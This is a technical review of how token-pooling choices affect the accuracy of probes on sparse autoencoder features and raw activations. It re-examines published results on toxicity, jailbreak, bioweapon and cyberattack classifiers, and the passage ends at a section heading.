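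The length at which an experimenter cuts off long texts partly determines which of these conditions holds. The studies described so far use limits of 64, 128 and 1,024 tokens. With $p = 0.001$, a feature misfires at least once in 6% of 64-token texts, 12% of 128-token texts and 64% of 1,024-token texts. A signal on one token is 16 times as large after averaging over 64 tokens as after averaging over 1,024. A ranking of pooling rules based on 64-token texts may therefore not hold for 1,024-token texts.

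### Length as a shortcut

A pooled vector can also encode the length of the text, and a summed one always does. If a feature averages $\mu$ per token, its expected sum over $T$ tokens is $T\mu$, so any feature that fires steadily (such as the one for English prose in the example) works as a token counter. Differences in length can hide a real difference between classes. Suppose a feature averages 0.6 per token in positive texts and 0.5 in negative ones. A positive text of 400 tokens sums to 240 and a negative text of 600 tokens sums to 300, so the negative text has the larger sum despite its lower average. If the positive training texts happen to be longer, the probe can also score well by measuring length, but it will then fail on texts where that pattern is absent.

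Binarising the sum with a fixed threshold doesn't remove the problem. Gallifant and colleagues apply a threshold of 1 to the sum, whatever the text's length. If a single firing is already stronger than 1, one misfire is enough to pass the threshold, and misfires accumulate exactly as they do for the maximum. Weaker misfires can still pass it when their sum exceeds 1. Suppose a feature misfires on one token in a thousand with a value of 0.4, so that it needs three misfires to pass. It passes in 0.015% of texts of 100 tokens, 8% of texts of 1,000 tokens and 58% of texts of 3,000 tokens.

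The mean still depends on text length if it includes the start-of-text marker, even though it divides by the number of tokens $T$. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports 62 features in Llama 3.1 that fire almost exclusively on that marker. If such a feature is always 50 on the marker and zero elsewhere, its mean is 5 for a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 for a text of 1,000.

Text length can affect features even without pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token and looked for the single feature that best classified each of their datasets. Feature 106376 was the best for four datasets, and they concluded that it was separating the texts by length. Its AUC was 1.000 on a dataset whose name, "cm_isshort", suggests that length was the label. The other three datasets come from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, and its AUC on them was between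 0.988 and 0.991, even though length ought to be irrelevant there. In a left-to-right model, the last token can carry information about its own position, which is probably why the feature tracks length.

A language model's description of the feature mentions mathematical and programming notation but not length, so someone checking the probe by reading feature descriptions would have missed the shortcut. Two of the AG News datasets also appear in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of pooling rules, where every method scored 1.000 on both, whether it used SAE features or raw activations. Datasets like these can't help researchers choose between pooling rules. A simple check is to fit a classifier whose only input is the number of tokens. If its AUC is close to the probe's, the probe may have learned little besides length.

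### What happens on very long inputs

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied text length for a probe on pooled SAE features, or to have reported such a probe's accuracy by length. The nearest evidence comes from probes on raw activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes discussed below only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but also tested them on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They made these long prompts by combining a short request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

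| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Trained with attention, tested with maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
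| Highest average over any 10 tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

(A head is one set of learned weights. These probes take the maximum for each head separately and add the results.)

The simple model correctly predicts the direction of the errors. Mean and attention pooling miss a short request among hundreds of thousands of other tokens, while max pooling finds nearly every request but raises far more false alarms on long prompts than on short ones.

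The model exaggerates the effect. If the short harmless prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, for example, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would rise to about 93% at 900,000 tokens with independent tokens, but the first maximum probe flagged only 7.8%. Some of the false alarms may also come from the cutoffs, which Kramár and colleagues set on short prompts. They warn that many of their results have wide error bars, so the differences among the three maximum probes are less reliable than the difference between the maximum and the mean.

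These probes pool token scores computed from raw activations, on inputs nearly a thousand times longer than the longest texts in most SAE studies. Dilution might affect SAE features less because most of their values are zero, but there is no obvious reason why their false positives should accumulate more slowly.

### Remedies and what they cost

Ignoring weak firings is the most direct way to reduce misfires. To keep the chance of a false alarm below $\epsilon$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the misfire rate must be no more than about $\epsilon/T$ per token. For a 1% chance at 1,000 tokens, the limit is one misfire in 100,000 tokens. A high enough threshold can achieve this, but it also removes weak mentions of the real concept, and the right threshold for 1,000 tokens is stricter than necessary for 50.

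Dividing the sum by $T$ removes its growth with length and brings back dilution. Search engines have long used a compromise called BM25, which Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, applied to SAE features. They add up each feature's values over a document, take the square root, and use the result as the quantity $f$ in

$$\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{T}{\bar{T}}\right)}$$

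where $\bar{T}$ is the average length in the collection. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetition stops counting, and $b$ how strongly length counts against a document. Take $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, which are common choices in keyword search. In a document of average length, $f = 1$ gives 1 and $f = 16$ gives only 2.05. In a document ten times as long, $f = 1$ gives 0.21, so a brief mention loses four fifths of its weight. A feature whose summed value also grows tenfold has $f = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, which gives 0.56. It loses less than half its weight, and without the square root it would lose none.

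BM25 also weights each feature by its rarity, so a feature that fires in almost every document, perhaps through accumulated misfires, counts for very little. In Clavié and colleagues' tests, max-pooling was slightly but consistently worse than the sum. They think the maximum discards evidence from repeated weak firings. Their task was ranking documents for a query, and nobody seems to have tried BM25's correction on a trained SAE probe.

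Another option is to require a feature to fire more than once. If a feature misfires on one token in a thousand, its largest value is above zero in 63% of 1,000-token texts, but its third-largest value is above zero in only 8%. However, the third-largest value misses a concept mentioned on only one or two tokens. Averaging the three largest values keeps such a concept but weakens it, so a single firing of 6 becomes 2, however long the text. A quantile requires more firings as the text gets longer. The 99th percentile is above zero only if the feature fires on roughly 1% of tokens or more, which removes nearly all misfires in a 1,000-token text but also misses a concept that appears five times.

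The last probe in the table combines the mean and the maximum. It averages over every window of 10 tokens, with learned weights, and then takes the highest result. With equal weights, a signal or a misfire on a single token would shrink by a factor of 10 at most, regardless of the length of the text. A longer text still has more windows in which noise can reach a high value, and the probe doesn't add up evidence from different windows. Someone also has to choose the window size.

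One can also reverse the order, taking the maximum within each piece of text and then averaging over the pieces. For features that are simply on or off, Boureau and colleagues found a shortcut that needs no pieces. If a feature fires on a fraction $a$ of the tokens, compute

$$1-(1-a)^P$$

which is the chance that it would fire at least once in an excerpt of $P$ independent tokens. Because $P$ is now a setting and no longer the length of the text, a misfire rate of 0.001 gives about 9.5% with $P = 100$, whether the text has 500 tokens or 5,000. A single firing in a long text still fades, though for $P = 100$ its value is up to 100 times as large as with the plain mean. In one image-recognition test with 256 binary features, this rule reached 42.0% accuracy, compared with 35.8% for the best version of the maximum and 32.4% for the best version of the mean. Whether it would help with SAE features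 on text is an open question.

An experimenter can also change the texts instead of the pooling rule. Cutting them all to the same length removes length as a cue, but it also discards any evidence in the part cut off. Training on long texts instead lets the probe adapt to them. When Kramár and colleagues did this with attention pooling, the share of long attacks the probe missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%. The probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, and training cost 22 times as much.

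## Why did two early studies put pooled features ahead of raw activations?

Two studies gave pooled SAE features their early reputation as classifiers. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published preliminary results in October 2024 and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Gallifant and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, circulated the results early in 2025 and presented them that November at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Both groups reported that SAE features did better than raw activations when they pooled the features across all tokens. In both studies, something other than the SAE could account for at least part of the improvement.

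### Anthropic's classifier for biology prompts

Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful prompts related to bioweapons from harmless ones. They then tested the classifiers on several other synthetic sets and on one set that people had written. They took the inputs from the middle layer of an 18-layer research model and of the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they used an SAE with a million features. For each penalty (L1 for features, L2 for raw activations), they chose the strength that worked best on held-out synthetic prompts.

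They tested last-token reading and max-pooling on both features and raw activations, so both kinds of input could use the whole prompt. On the small model's synthetic sets, max-pooled features did about as well as max-pooled raw activations, or perhaps slightly better, and both did much better than raw activations from the last token. Most of that improvement came from using every token, and the SAE added little or nothing. With Sonnet, max-pooled features did best on the synthetic sets.

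The order changed on the human-written prompts, where last-token reading beat max-pooling on the small model and raw activations slightly beat features on Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the extra active features let the max-pooled probe overfit the synthetic data. This can't fully explain the change if last-token reading also won for raw activations, as their wording suggests, because max-pooling raw activations leaves the probe with the same number of inputs. They mention accidental regularities in the synthetic prompts as another possible cause. In one they had found, a feature for a kind of formatting instruction, unrelated to harm, fired mostly on harmless prompts. A max-pooled probe can pick up such a regularity anywhere in the prompt, while a last-token probe can use it only if the model has carried that information to the last token.

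The SAE's training data further complicates the comparison. Bricken and colleagues added synthetic text about biology to it, which improved the feature probes on every test set except the human-written one. The SAE had therefore been trained on a lot of unlabelled text resembling the test prompts, while an ordinary probe on raw activations had not. Anyone building a classifier can use unlabelled data this way. But the extra biology text, like max-pooling, helped on synthetic prompts and not on human-written ones, and a deployed classifier would mostly face human-written prompts.

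The best result for features came from a synthetic set of prompts that Bricken and colleagues had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. Features reached an AUC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. They also describe a harmless medical question written in both ordinary spelling and text-message shorthand. The feature probe classified both versions as harmless, but the raw-activation probe classified them differently.

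This is better evidence than the results on ordinary synthetic prompts, because translation changes the form of a prompt without changing the request. Still, it is one test set, and the SAE used to get the 0.96 was trained on a mix of data that was 90% biology. A general-purpose SAE might not have done as well.

To close the gap to raw activations, they trained a separate classifier on the residual and gave the feature probe only that classifier's predicted probability, rather than the whole residual vector. On Sonnet, this single number made up for what the features lacked. But the example they report uses only the last token, so it doesn't show whether max-pooled features also leave useful information behind in the residuals of the other tokens.

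Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be the better choice when accuracy matters more than the specific benefits of features, which add considerable complexity. Kantamneni and colleagues later followed their suggestion of attention pooling to build a stronger baseline for comparison with SAE probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues also criticise the baseline that Bricken and colleagues did use. Besides their objection about privileged dimensions, they write that their own results show max-pooling works poorly on raw activations. But their table of results on pooled probes doesn't include max-pooled raw activations. The methods it lists for raw activations are using the last token, using attention, and compressing every token and joining the results end to end. The argument about dimensions is a good reason to expect max-pooling to handicap raw activations,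 but on Anthropic's synthetic prompts it made them work much better. Max-pooling may have been a poor way to combine raw activations and still better than using only one token.

### Gallifant and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2

Gallifant and colleagues wanted practical guidance on building classifiers from SAEs that already exist. They trained none of their own and took Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, at an early, a middle and a late layer of three models:

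| Model | Layers | SAE widths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5, 12, 19 | about 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9, 20, 31 | about 16,000 and 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B-IT (trained to follow instructions) | 9, 20, 31 | about 16,000 and 131,000 |

They summed features over tokens in three selection settings (all features, the top 20 per token and the top 50 per token), each with and without binarisation. They then classified the texts using logistic regression with an L2 penalty and scored the classifier with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

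The text datasets include toxic messages in five languages, jailbreak attempts, unsafe instructions and questions about elections. Some have many classes, such as a set of customer queries to a bank with 77 possible intents. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts labelled positive that really are positive) with recall (the share of positive texts that the classifier finds):

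$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7 give an F1 of 0.79. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the classifier's cutoff, and these scores can't be compared with Anthropic's.

SAE features reached a macro F1 above 0.8. The two 9B models averaged above 0.85, and the middle layers usually did best. Binarised sums of all features beat both baselines (a classifier on word counts and a probe on raw activations). The same held for predicting, from the question, whether Gemma 2 9B-IT would answer it correctly. On that task, the 2B model's features were nearly as good as the 9B model's own, and sometimes better. Gallifant and colleagues see this as a way for small models to oversee larger ones, but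 the probe may just have learned which questions are hard.

How large was the lead over raw activations? For toxicity detection in five languages they report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for binarised features and 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations, across different amounts of training data. Their layer-by-layer table for the same task shows a much closer contest, presumably because it averages over a different mix of training and test languages:

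| Model and test texts | Features, layers 9 / 20 / 31 | Raw activations, layers 9 / 20 / 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, original | 0.759 / 0.794 / 0.766 | 0.772 / 0.792 / 0.765 |
| 9B, translated into English | 0.763 / 0.798 / 0.771 | 0.771 / 0.794 / 0.766 |
| 9B-IT, original | 0.754 / 0.784 / 0.751 | 0.755 / 0.770 / 0.755 |
| 9B-IT, translated into English | 0.761 / 0.778 / 0.753 | 0.761 / 0.776 / 0.747 |

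Features do better in 7 of the 12 comparisons, raw activations do better in 4, and one is a tie. Features lead by less than 0.001 on average, and by 0.01 or more in only one comparison.

Gallifant and colleagues found that scores varied more with features than with raw activations when they trained on one language and tested on another, but they still preferred features for their higher peak scores. That is a weak reason, since a method with more variable results will tend to have a higher peak even if it is no better on average. Features also had more chances to reach a high score. With three layers, two widths, three selection settings and binarisation on or off, there are 36 ways to build a feature probe for each model but only three ways to build a raw-activation probe, one per layer.

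In the main plots, the raw-activation baseline is a single line that averages the best score on each task over all three models. Using the best scores makes the baseline harder to beat, but including the 2B model lowers it, so some of the 9B models' apparent lead over it may reflect the size of the language model.

### Two changes at once

All of this matters less than which tokens each probe could use. Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE probe features from every token and the baseline the raw activation of the last token alone. To separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the extra tokens, one needs four probes:

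| | Last token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Bricken and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues (maximum) |
| SAE features | Bricken and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues (maximum), Gallifant and colleagues (sum) |

Suppose raw activations from the last token score 0.80 and SAE features from all tokens score 0.85. If raw activations from all tokens also score 0.80, the extra 0.05 comes from the SAE. If they score 0.88, pooling raised the score by 0.08 and the SAE lowered it by 0.03. Gallifant and colleagues' results are consistent with either case.

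Last-token reading may be a particular disadvantage on tasks like theirs, since a single word near the beginning can make a message toxic.

In a post announcing the paper, Gallifant and colleagues wrote that SAE features "can outperform the residual stream overall". Their experiments support the narrower claim that SAE features pooled across all token positions can outperform the residual stream at a single position.

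Kantamneni and Engels also found an advantage for pooled features at first. They reported it after a two-week project, in a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later dropped that title and described their results as "substantially more negative", partly because a raw-activation probe with attention over all tokens removed most of the advantage.

Pooling may not fully explain the disagreement between the two groups, however. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against saying that one study pooled and the other did not, because Kantamneni and colleagues tested features both with and without pooling. The studies also differ in which features they keep, how they train the classifier and what they compare it with. Nobody has isolated the effect of each difference.

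Gallifant and colleagues found that wider SAEs gave worse classifiers, especially without binarisation, which surprised them because Kantamneni's early work had suggested the opposite. The results probably differed because the two groups used different numbers of features. Gallifant and colleagues used every feature, so going from 16,000 to 131,000 features multiplied the number of weights by eight and gave the classifier more room to overfit. Kantamneni and colleagues used a fixed number of features whatever the width, and in their later paper width made little difference.

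### Does binarising features help?

Gallifant and colleagues use binarised sums of all features by default. They argue that binarising makes the vectors compact, adds a nonlinear step before a linear classifier and filters out weak features. But binarising could lower the score when they kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token, and in some settings unbinarised selections did slightly better than the default. They chose the default partly because it avoids ranking features at every token.

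When Kantamneni and colleagues binarised pooled features, again with a threshold of 1, the probes got worse. They say they followed Gallifant and colleagues in applying the threshold after "max-pooling". But they took each feature's maximum over the tokens, while Gallifant and colleagues had taken the sum and called it "max-pooling", which makes the mix-up understandable.

A threshold of 1 asks a different question of a maximum than of a sum. With the maximum, the question is whether the feature was ever stronger than 1 on a single token. With the sum, it is whether all its firings together exceed 1:

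| Feature's activity in a text | Maximum | Sum | Maximum above 1? | Sum above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on one token | 6 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 on one token | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | no |
| 0.5 on ten tokens | 0.5 | 5 | no | yes |

Feature values are never negative, so a feature's sum is at least as large as its maximum. Any feature whose maximum passes the threshold therefore also passes on its sum, and the two rules disagree only about features that fire weakly and often. Whether those features pass on their sum depends on the length of the text. A sum above 1 is the same as a mean above $1/T$ in a text of $T$ tokens, so a feature has to average more than 0.1 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.002 in a text of 500. A fixed threshold on the maximum can't reproduce this dependence on length.

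In practice the two binarised vectors may be more similar than they look here. Both groups used Gemma Scope SAEs with JumpReLU, where a feature is either zero or above a threshold learned for that feature. If the threshold is 1 or more, the feature can't fire at 0.5, and the last row of the table never occurs. The binarised sum and maximum are then identical, and both record only whether the feature fired anywhere. Kantamneni and colleagues list five sentences on which one feature had values between 14 and 23, so firings can be far stronger than 1. But these were the feature's strongest responses, so they are little evidence of how weak its weakest are.

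Both groups could be right even if their binarised vectors were identical, because Gallifant and colleagues compared theirs with the plain sum, while Kantamneni and colleagues compared theirs with the plain maximum. If the maximum is better than the binarised vector and the binarised vector is better than the sum, binarising will help in the first study and hurt in the second.

There is some reason to expect that order. Suppose a feature fires with a value of 6 on a tenth of all tokens. Its sum is 12 in a text of 20 tokens and 240 in a text of 400, so a linear classifier's input differs twentyfold even if the label has nothing to do with length. Binarising the sums removes this difference by turning both into 1. The maximum is already 6 in both texts, so binarising it removes no length difference but still discards how strongly the feature fired.

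An L2 penalty may add to the benefit of binarising sums. If one feature's sums are around 1 and another's around 100, the weaker feature needs a weight 100 times as large to have the same influence, and that weight adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty. Binarising puts both features on the same scale. Rescaling each feature before training would do that too, while preserving how strongly it activates in each text.

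Other differences between the experiments could also matter:

- Gallifant and colleagues fed all features to the classifier, so dropping weak ones could help. Kantamneni and colleagues had already narrowed the list to 128 features, which leaves binarising less to filter. Gallifant and colleagues' own top-20 and top-50 results fit this explanation, since there too binarising could hurt once an earlier step had removed the weak features.
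- Several of Gallifant and colleagues' datasets consist of short texts such as tweets and bank queries. With about 100 active features per token, a query of 15 tokens can switch on at most 1,500 of the SAE's 16,384 features. A text of 400 tokens has 40,000 firings, more than two per feature on average, so the common features are on in nearly every long text and a binary value for them carries little information. Kantamneni and colleagues' texts run to 1,024 tokens.

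Settling the matter would require comparing the plain sum, the plain maximum and the binarised version of each on the same texts, once with all features and once with a selected few. Neither group did this. For now, binarising looks like a reasonable fix for summed features, but there is no good evidence that it improves max-pooled ones.

### How much information is in a feature's strength?

The dispute is partly about whether it is enough to know that a feature fired, without knowing how strongly. Anthropic's experiments weakly suggest that it often is. Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a series of yes-or-no tests on single inputs. In one small tree they drew, the tests on features all had cutoffs close to zero, so in effect they checked only whether each feature had fired. Trees on features beat trees on raw activations, as one would expect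 if a single feature means more than a single raw dimension. Logistic regression, which uses strengths, beat both. But the trees had a depth of five and could apply at most five tests to any one prompt, so their lower scores may have nothing to do with ignoring strength.

Others have warned against assuming that strength is irrelevant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that an SAE feature can fire at a wide range of strengths, so fully understanding it requires either explaining the strength or showing that it makes no difference. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) raises the concern that the exact activation values may contain information nobody can interpret. A binarised probe cannot use that information, which makes the probe easier to interpret but may also make it less accurate.

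An ordinary SAE learns to rebuild activations from exact feature strengths, so applying a threshold afterwards removes information it was trained to use. The alternative is to train with zeros and ones from the start. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* does this for SAE features. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, do it for vectors that each represent a whole document, so there is no sum or maximum over tokens to threshold. Their usual code has 16 binary features, with a target of six active per document, and the decoder has to rebuild the document's vector from those alone. On AG News, 87% of the articles had five to seven active features.

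## Do SAE features still lose when every token is used?

On average, SAE features still do worse than raw activations when every token is used. The gap is about as large as when both use only the last token, although it narrows or disappears on some kinds of task. The fullest evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose main experiments covered 113 datasets but used only the last token. In a smaller follow-up, they pooled the SAE features over all tokens. They also built a raw-activation probe that could use every token, which Gallifant and colleagues had not done.

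### The main experiments

All 113 datasets have yes-or-no labels. Some of the tasks are easy, such as recognising spam. Kantamneni and colleagues included others because they expected probes to struggle with them, such as judging from a headline whether the article ran on the front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the raw activation of the last token at layer 20. They trained the probes on up to 1,024 examples, and the test sets averaged 1,945 examples.

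They trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For SAE features they used only logistic regression, on the $k$ features whose class means differed most. In a preliminary run over the Gemma Scope SAEs for that layer, a higher L0 and a larger $k$ gave better probes, while width hardly mattered. They therefore took the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features) and set $k$ to 16 or 128.

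They picked layer 20 because raw-activation probes did best there, which favours raw activations. But they picked L0 and $k$ using test scores, which favours SAE features, and they acknowledge that this slightly leaks test data.

### The quiver of arrows

If you train enough probes, some will score well on the test data by luck, so reporting the best score can be misleading. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", which simulates a practitioner who has several methods and must choose one before seeing the test data.

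Let $P$ be a set of probing methods. For each dataset, the practitioner computes every method's AUC on validation data (examples held out from training), picks the method with the highest one, and records that method's AUC on the test set as $\text{AUC}_P$. If $P'$ is the same set with feature probes added, the value of having features is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{P'} - \text{AUC}_{P}$$

Here is a made-up case:

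| Probe | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees on raw activations | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression on features | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Without features, the practitioner picks logistic regression on raw activations and gets 0.89. With features, they pick the feature probe and get 0.87, so $\Delta$ is −0.02. Adding a method can therefore lower the final score if the method's validation score is misleadingly high.

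Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the procedure puts features at some disadvantage. Three widths and two values of $k$ make six feature probes, and each adds another chance for a probe to do well on the validation data by luck. But features also lost in a direct comparison between the best feature probe and the best baseline.

Switching from test to validation scores had already changed one of the researchers' conclusions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the paper's two lead authors, reports that features at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they took the highest test AUC. When they chose by validation AUC, they could no longer tell in advance which method would win, so the earlier wins were probably chance.

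With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure selected a feature probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding features slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since an SAE discards information. They hoped features would help where a probe on raw activations is hard to train, so they tried four harder conditions:

- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2
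- unbalanced classes, with positives making up between 5% and 95% of the examples
- wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples
- test texts that differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language.

Features gave no overall improvement in any of the conditions. For the last two, they compared a single feature probe with logistic regression, because validation data that is mislabelled or unlike the test set is a poor guide for choosing between methods. They repeated the first three conditions on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and again found no improvement.

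### Three win rates

Those results all use one token per text, so they don't show whether features would do better with access to the other tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in three steps, comparing features with raw activations on a random sample of their datasets, with $k = 128$ throughout.

1. Both sides read only the last token. Features won on 2.2% of the datasets.
2. Features used their maximum over all tokens, while raw activations still came from the last token. Features won on 19.6%.
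3. Raw activations could also use attention pooling, and each side could choose between its last-token and pooled probes. Features won on 8.7%.

The second step has the same imbalance as Gallifant and colleagues' study, and it raised the win rate ninefold. The third step removes the imbalance, and more than half of the wins disappeared. EleutherAI, a research group that later studied attention pooling, calls this the earliest use of such probes it knows of.

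The win rates look more precise than they are. The paper reports a sample of 60 datasets, but its results table has 46 rows, and neither the caption nor the description of the test explains the difference. The rates evidently come from the 46, since 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7% match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46 but no whole number out of 60. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets, from nine to four.

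The paper doesn't say how large a lead counts as a win. Counting only leads of more than 0.005 in the printed test AUCs reproduces all three figures, so the paper may have used a similar threshold. Choosing probes by validation AUC could also have produced the same figures. If a lead of any size counts, the wins are 1, 12 and 8, and attention pooling removes only a third of the 12.

A win rate also leaves out what happened on the other datasets. Applying the 0.005 margin in both directions, and taking the best printed test AUC on each side, gives this count:

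| Comparison | Features ahead | Raw activations ahead | Within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the last token | 1 | 24 | 21 |
| Features pooled by maximum, raw from the last token | 9 | 15 | 22 |
| Best of last token and maximum against best of last token and attention | 4 | 16 | 26 |

Many results are close, partly because of a ceiling effect. On 19 of the 46 datasets, raw activations from the last token score 0.995 or more, so no method could beat them by more than 0.005. Max-pooled features beat last-token raw activations on a third of the other 27 datasets.

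Attention pooling removed six of the features' nine wins in the second row, but it clearly beat the features on only three of those datasets: hate speech, sad tweets, and whether a place is in Manhattan. On the other three, the two methods were within 0.002 of each other. The features now have four wins, including a new one on a common-sense question set, where features from the last token do best. In the abstract published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Kantamneni and colleagues say that simple baselines achieve "similar results" to pooled features. That is a fair description of most of the datasets, but on the rest, raw activations win four times as often as features.

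### What the averages add

Kantamneni and colleagues print an AUC for every dataset and method but no averages. Averaging the 46 rows gives:

| How the probe uses the tokens | Raw activations | Features, L0 of 68 | Features, L0 of 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.919 |
| Maximum | not reported | 0.922 | 0.924 |
| Mean | not reported | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| Attention | 0.940 | not reported | not reported |
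| Each token compressed to 20 numbers, then joined | 0.874 | not reported | not reported |

These numbers complete the four-way comparison missing from Gallifant and colleagues' study, although features and raw activations are pooled by different rules. With the denser SAE, using all tokens instead of the last one raises the score by 0.005 for features and 0.006 for raw activations. Features score 0.015 below raw activations at the last token and 0.016 below when both are pooled, so pooling barely changes the gap. Features lose because of the encoding or the probe built on it, regardless of which tokens the probe can use.

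Excluding the 21 datasets on which last-token raw activations score 0.99 or higher widens the gaps between the methods but doesn't change their ranking. On the remaining 25, attention on raw activations averages 0.893, last-token raw activations 0.880, max-pooled features 0.865 and last-token features 0.855.

Max-pooling helps the sparser SAE more. At the last token, the SAE with an L0 of 68 trails the one with an L0 of 408 by 0.011, but with max-pooling it trails by only 0.002. This is probably because a concept the sparser SAE leaves out at the last token may appear at an earlier one.

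Max-pooling features clearly works better than mean-pooling them on these datasets. With an L0 of 408, the maximum beats the mean on 39 datasets, ties on six and loses on one. The largest gap is on a dataset about whether a US place is in New York's time zone, where the maximum scores 0.957 and the mean 0.754. These texts are probably just place names. If so, the early tokens are often fragments of a name that are little help in locating the place, and the mean weights them as heavily as the token that completes the name.

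### Which tasks gain from the maximum, and which lose?

The average gain of 0.005 from max-pooling features hides large changes in both directions. With an L0 of 408, the maximum beats last-token reading on 21 datasets, loses on 20 and ties on five. These are some of the largest changes:

| Task | Features, last token | Features, maximum | Raw, last token | Raw, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this message hate speech? | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.722 | 0.812 |
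| Is this tweet happy? | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| Is this tweet sad? | 0.672 | 0.746 | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| Is this medical text about digestive diseases? | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.618 | 0.655 |
| Is this headline about Iran? | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| Is this answer to a question about everyday physics right? | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.885 | 0.903 |
| Does one sentence neither follow from nor contradict another? | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
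| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.891 | 0.867 |
| Is this person a singer? | 0.946 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| Is this person a journalist? | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.961 | 0.935 |

In the first five tasks, the evidence is in particular words, which can appear anywhere in the text. The last token's activation may not retain that evidence, but max-pooling keeps any feature that fires on it. Max-pooled features beat last-token raw activations on all five tasks, by 0.007 to 0.068.

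The next three tasks depend on how two parts of a text relate. For example, the same words can appear in a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. The model can compare the two parts only after it has processed both, so the useful features fire at or near the end of the text.

Max-pooling can hide those features, because a higher value at an earlier token replaces the value at the last one. Suppose a feature for mistaken claims has a value of 4 at the last token when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. If it also reaches 5 on some word in the question, its maximum is 5 whether the answer is right or wrong. Pooling also brings in many features for the topic of the question. Some of them will differ between right and wrong answers in the training data by chance, and they can take up places among the 128 selected features.

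The occupation tasks look different, but the explanation may be similar. Retrieving facts about a person often requires the full name, which the model has processed only after the final part of the surname. Features that fire on a common first name may reflect other people who share it.

Seven more datasets test for a fixed phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". Last-token raw activations score 0.998 or more on all seven. That would be surprising if the phrase could come anywhere in the text, so the texts probably end with it. Max-pooling lowers the SAE features' AUC on all seven, by 0.002 to 0.023.

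The phrase and occupation datasets come from the earlier probing study by Gurnee and colleagues, and they make up half of the 20 datasets on which max-pooling does worse. The average over the 46 datasets therefore depends a good deal on the mix of tasks. More moderation and topic tasks would have made max-pooling look better, and more questions and sentence pairs would have made it look worse.

Attention pooling can adapt to both kinds of task because it learns which tokens to weight. On the physics questions it scores 0.903, while taking the maximum lowers the features' score to 0.790. But it beats last-token raw activations on only 18 datasets and does worse on 21, including both occupation tasks in the table. Its average is higher because its gains, such as the rise from 0.780 to 0.872 on places in Manhattan, are larger than its losses.

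### The missing column

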